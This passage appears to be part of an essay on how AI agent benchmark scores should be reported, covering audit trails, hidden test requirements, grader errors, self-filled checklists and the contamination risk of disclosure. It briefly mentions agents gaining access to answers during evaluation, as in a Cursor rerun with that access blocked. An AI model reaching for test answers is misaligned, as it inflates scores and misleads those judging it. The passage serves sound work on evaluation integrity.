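Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants a score to be reported with audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing anything about the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted.

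The complete information condition belongs on that list, along with any limit on submissions and anything the prompt prohibited. Publishing the condition takes little effort, and without it a reader can't tell which row of the table applies.

Audit results are useful only if the auditor explains how they chose the tasks to inspect. OpenAI's two audits selected tasks differently, so their defect rates can't be compared directly. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual SWE-bench Pro tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the broken ones. Developers also have an incentive not to look for defects, because a benchmark whose developers find and publish them will seem worse than one whose developers never looked.

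A second score can come from cleaner tasks or from the same tasks under another condition. Cleaner tasks may also be easier or harder, so the difference between the two scores mixes task quality with difficulty. Rerunning the same tasks, as Cursor did with access to the answers blocked, isolates the effect of that access much better but can double the cost. When agents are expensive to run, rerunning a random sample of the tasks would often be enough.

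Some errors would go undetected even with all of these disclosures. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below a specialised one. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so about half of its attempts went ungraded, and the leaderboard recorded them as failures. Grading them by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap. Liu recommends that evaluators publish the share of attempts that the grader scored, record whether the agent or the grader performed each logged action, and use a fixed version of the grading software. Liu found these errors using only published records, which is a good reason to publish them.

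Checklists can make reporting more consistent. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports on its own benchmark under the three headings of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It says that a separate agent computes the scores on a held-out test set that the tested agent can't reach, and that the benchmark lacks a comparison with human researchers. This is much more than most papers report, but the developers filled in the checklist themselves, so an outsider would still have to test whether their attempt to isolate the answers succeeded.

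### Whether disclosure speeds up contamination

Details that an evaluator publishes about a hidden test can end up in the training data of later models. For example, OpenAI's February 2026 audit included the names `get_annotation` and `edit_only` to explain why two tasks were unfair, and any model trained on that page can now learn what the hidden tests require.

The objection applies to some disclosures much more than others. The network rules, the number of defective tasks and the share of attempts graded reveal no answers, and a list of the defective tasks reveals very little. Stating a hidden requirement reveals part of the test, but if the agent can't reasonably infer that requirement, it belongs in the task text anyway. Full records of successful runs are the most dangerous because they contain working solutions.

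The harm from publishing runs for an audit also depends on how secret the answers were. SWE-bench's fixes have been public for years, so published runs add little to what models can already learn. On a private benchmark, a single published run can permanently compromise a task by revealing its answer.

Zhu and colleagues recommend releasing the data and harness openly while guarding against contamination, and Bean and colleagues advise keeping some tasks back. An evaluator can do both by publishing part of the benchmark in full and keeping the rest private. If new models then improve faster on the published part, contamination is a likely reason.

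Outsiders can also use the published part to estimate how good the hidden part is, if the evaluator chooses the published tasks at random. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the evaluator releases 50, and independent reviewers find five of them broken. The defect rate for the whole set is then probably between about 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but the estimate is independent and 450 tasks remain secret. The evaluator must draw the sample before auditing the tasks, or let someone else draw it, because otherwise the evaluator could publish the 50 best tasks.
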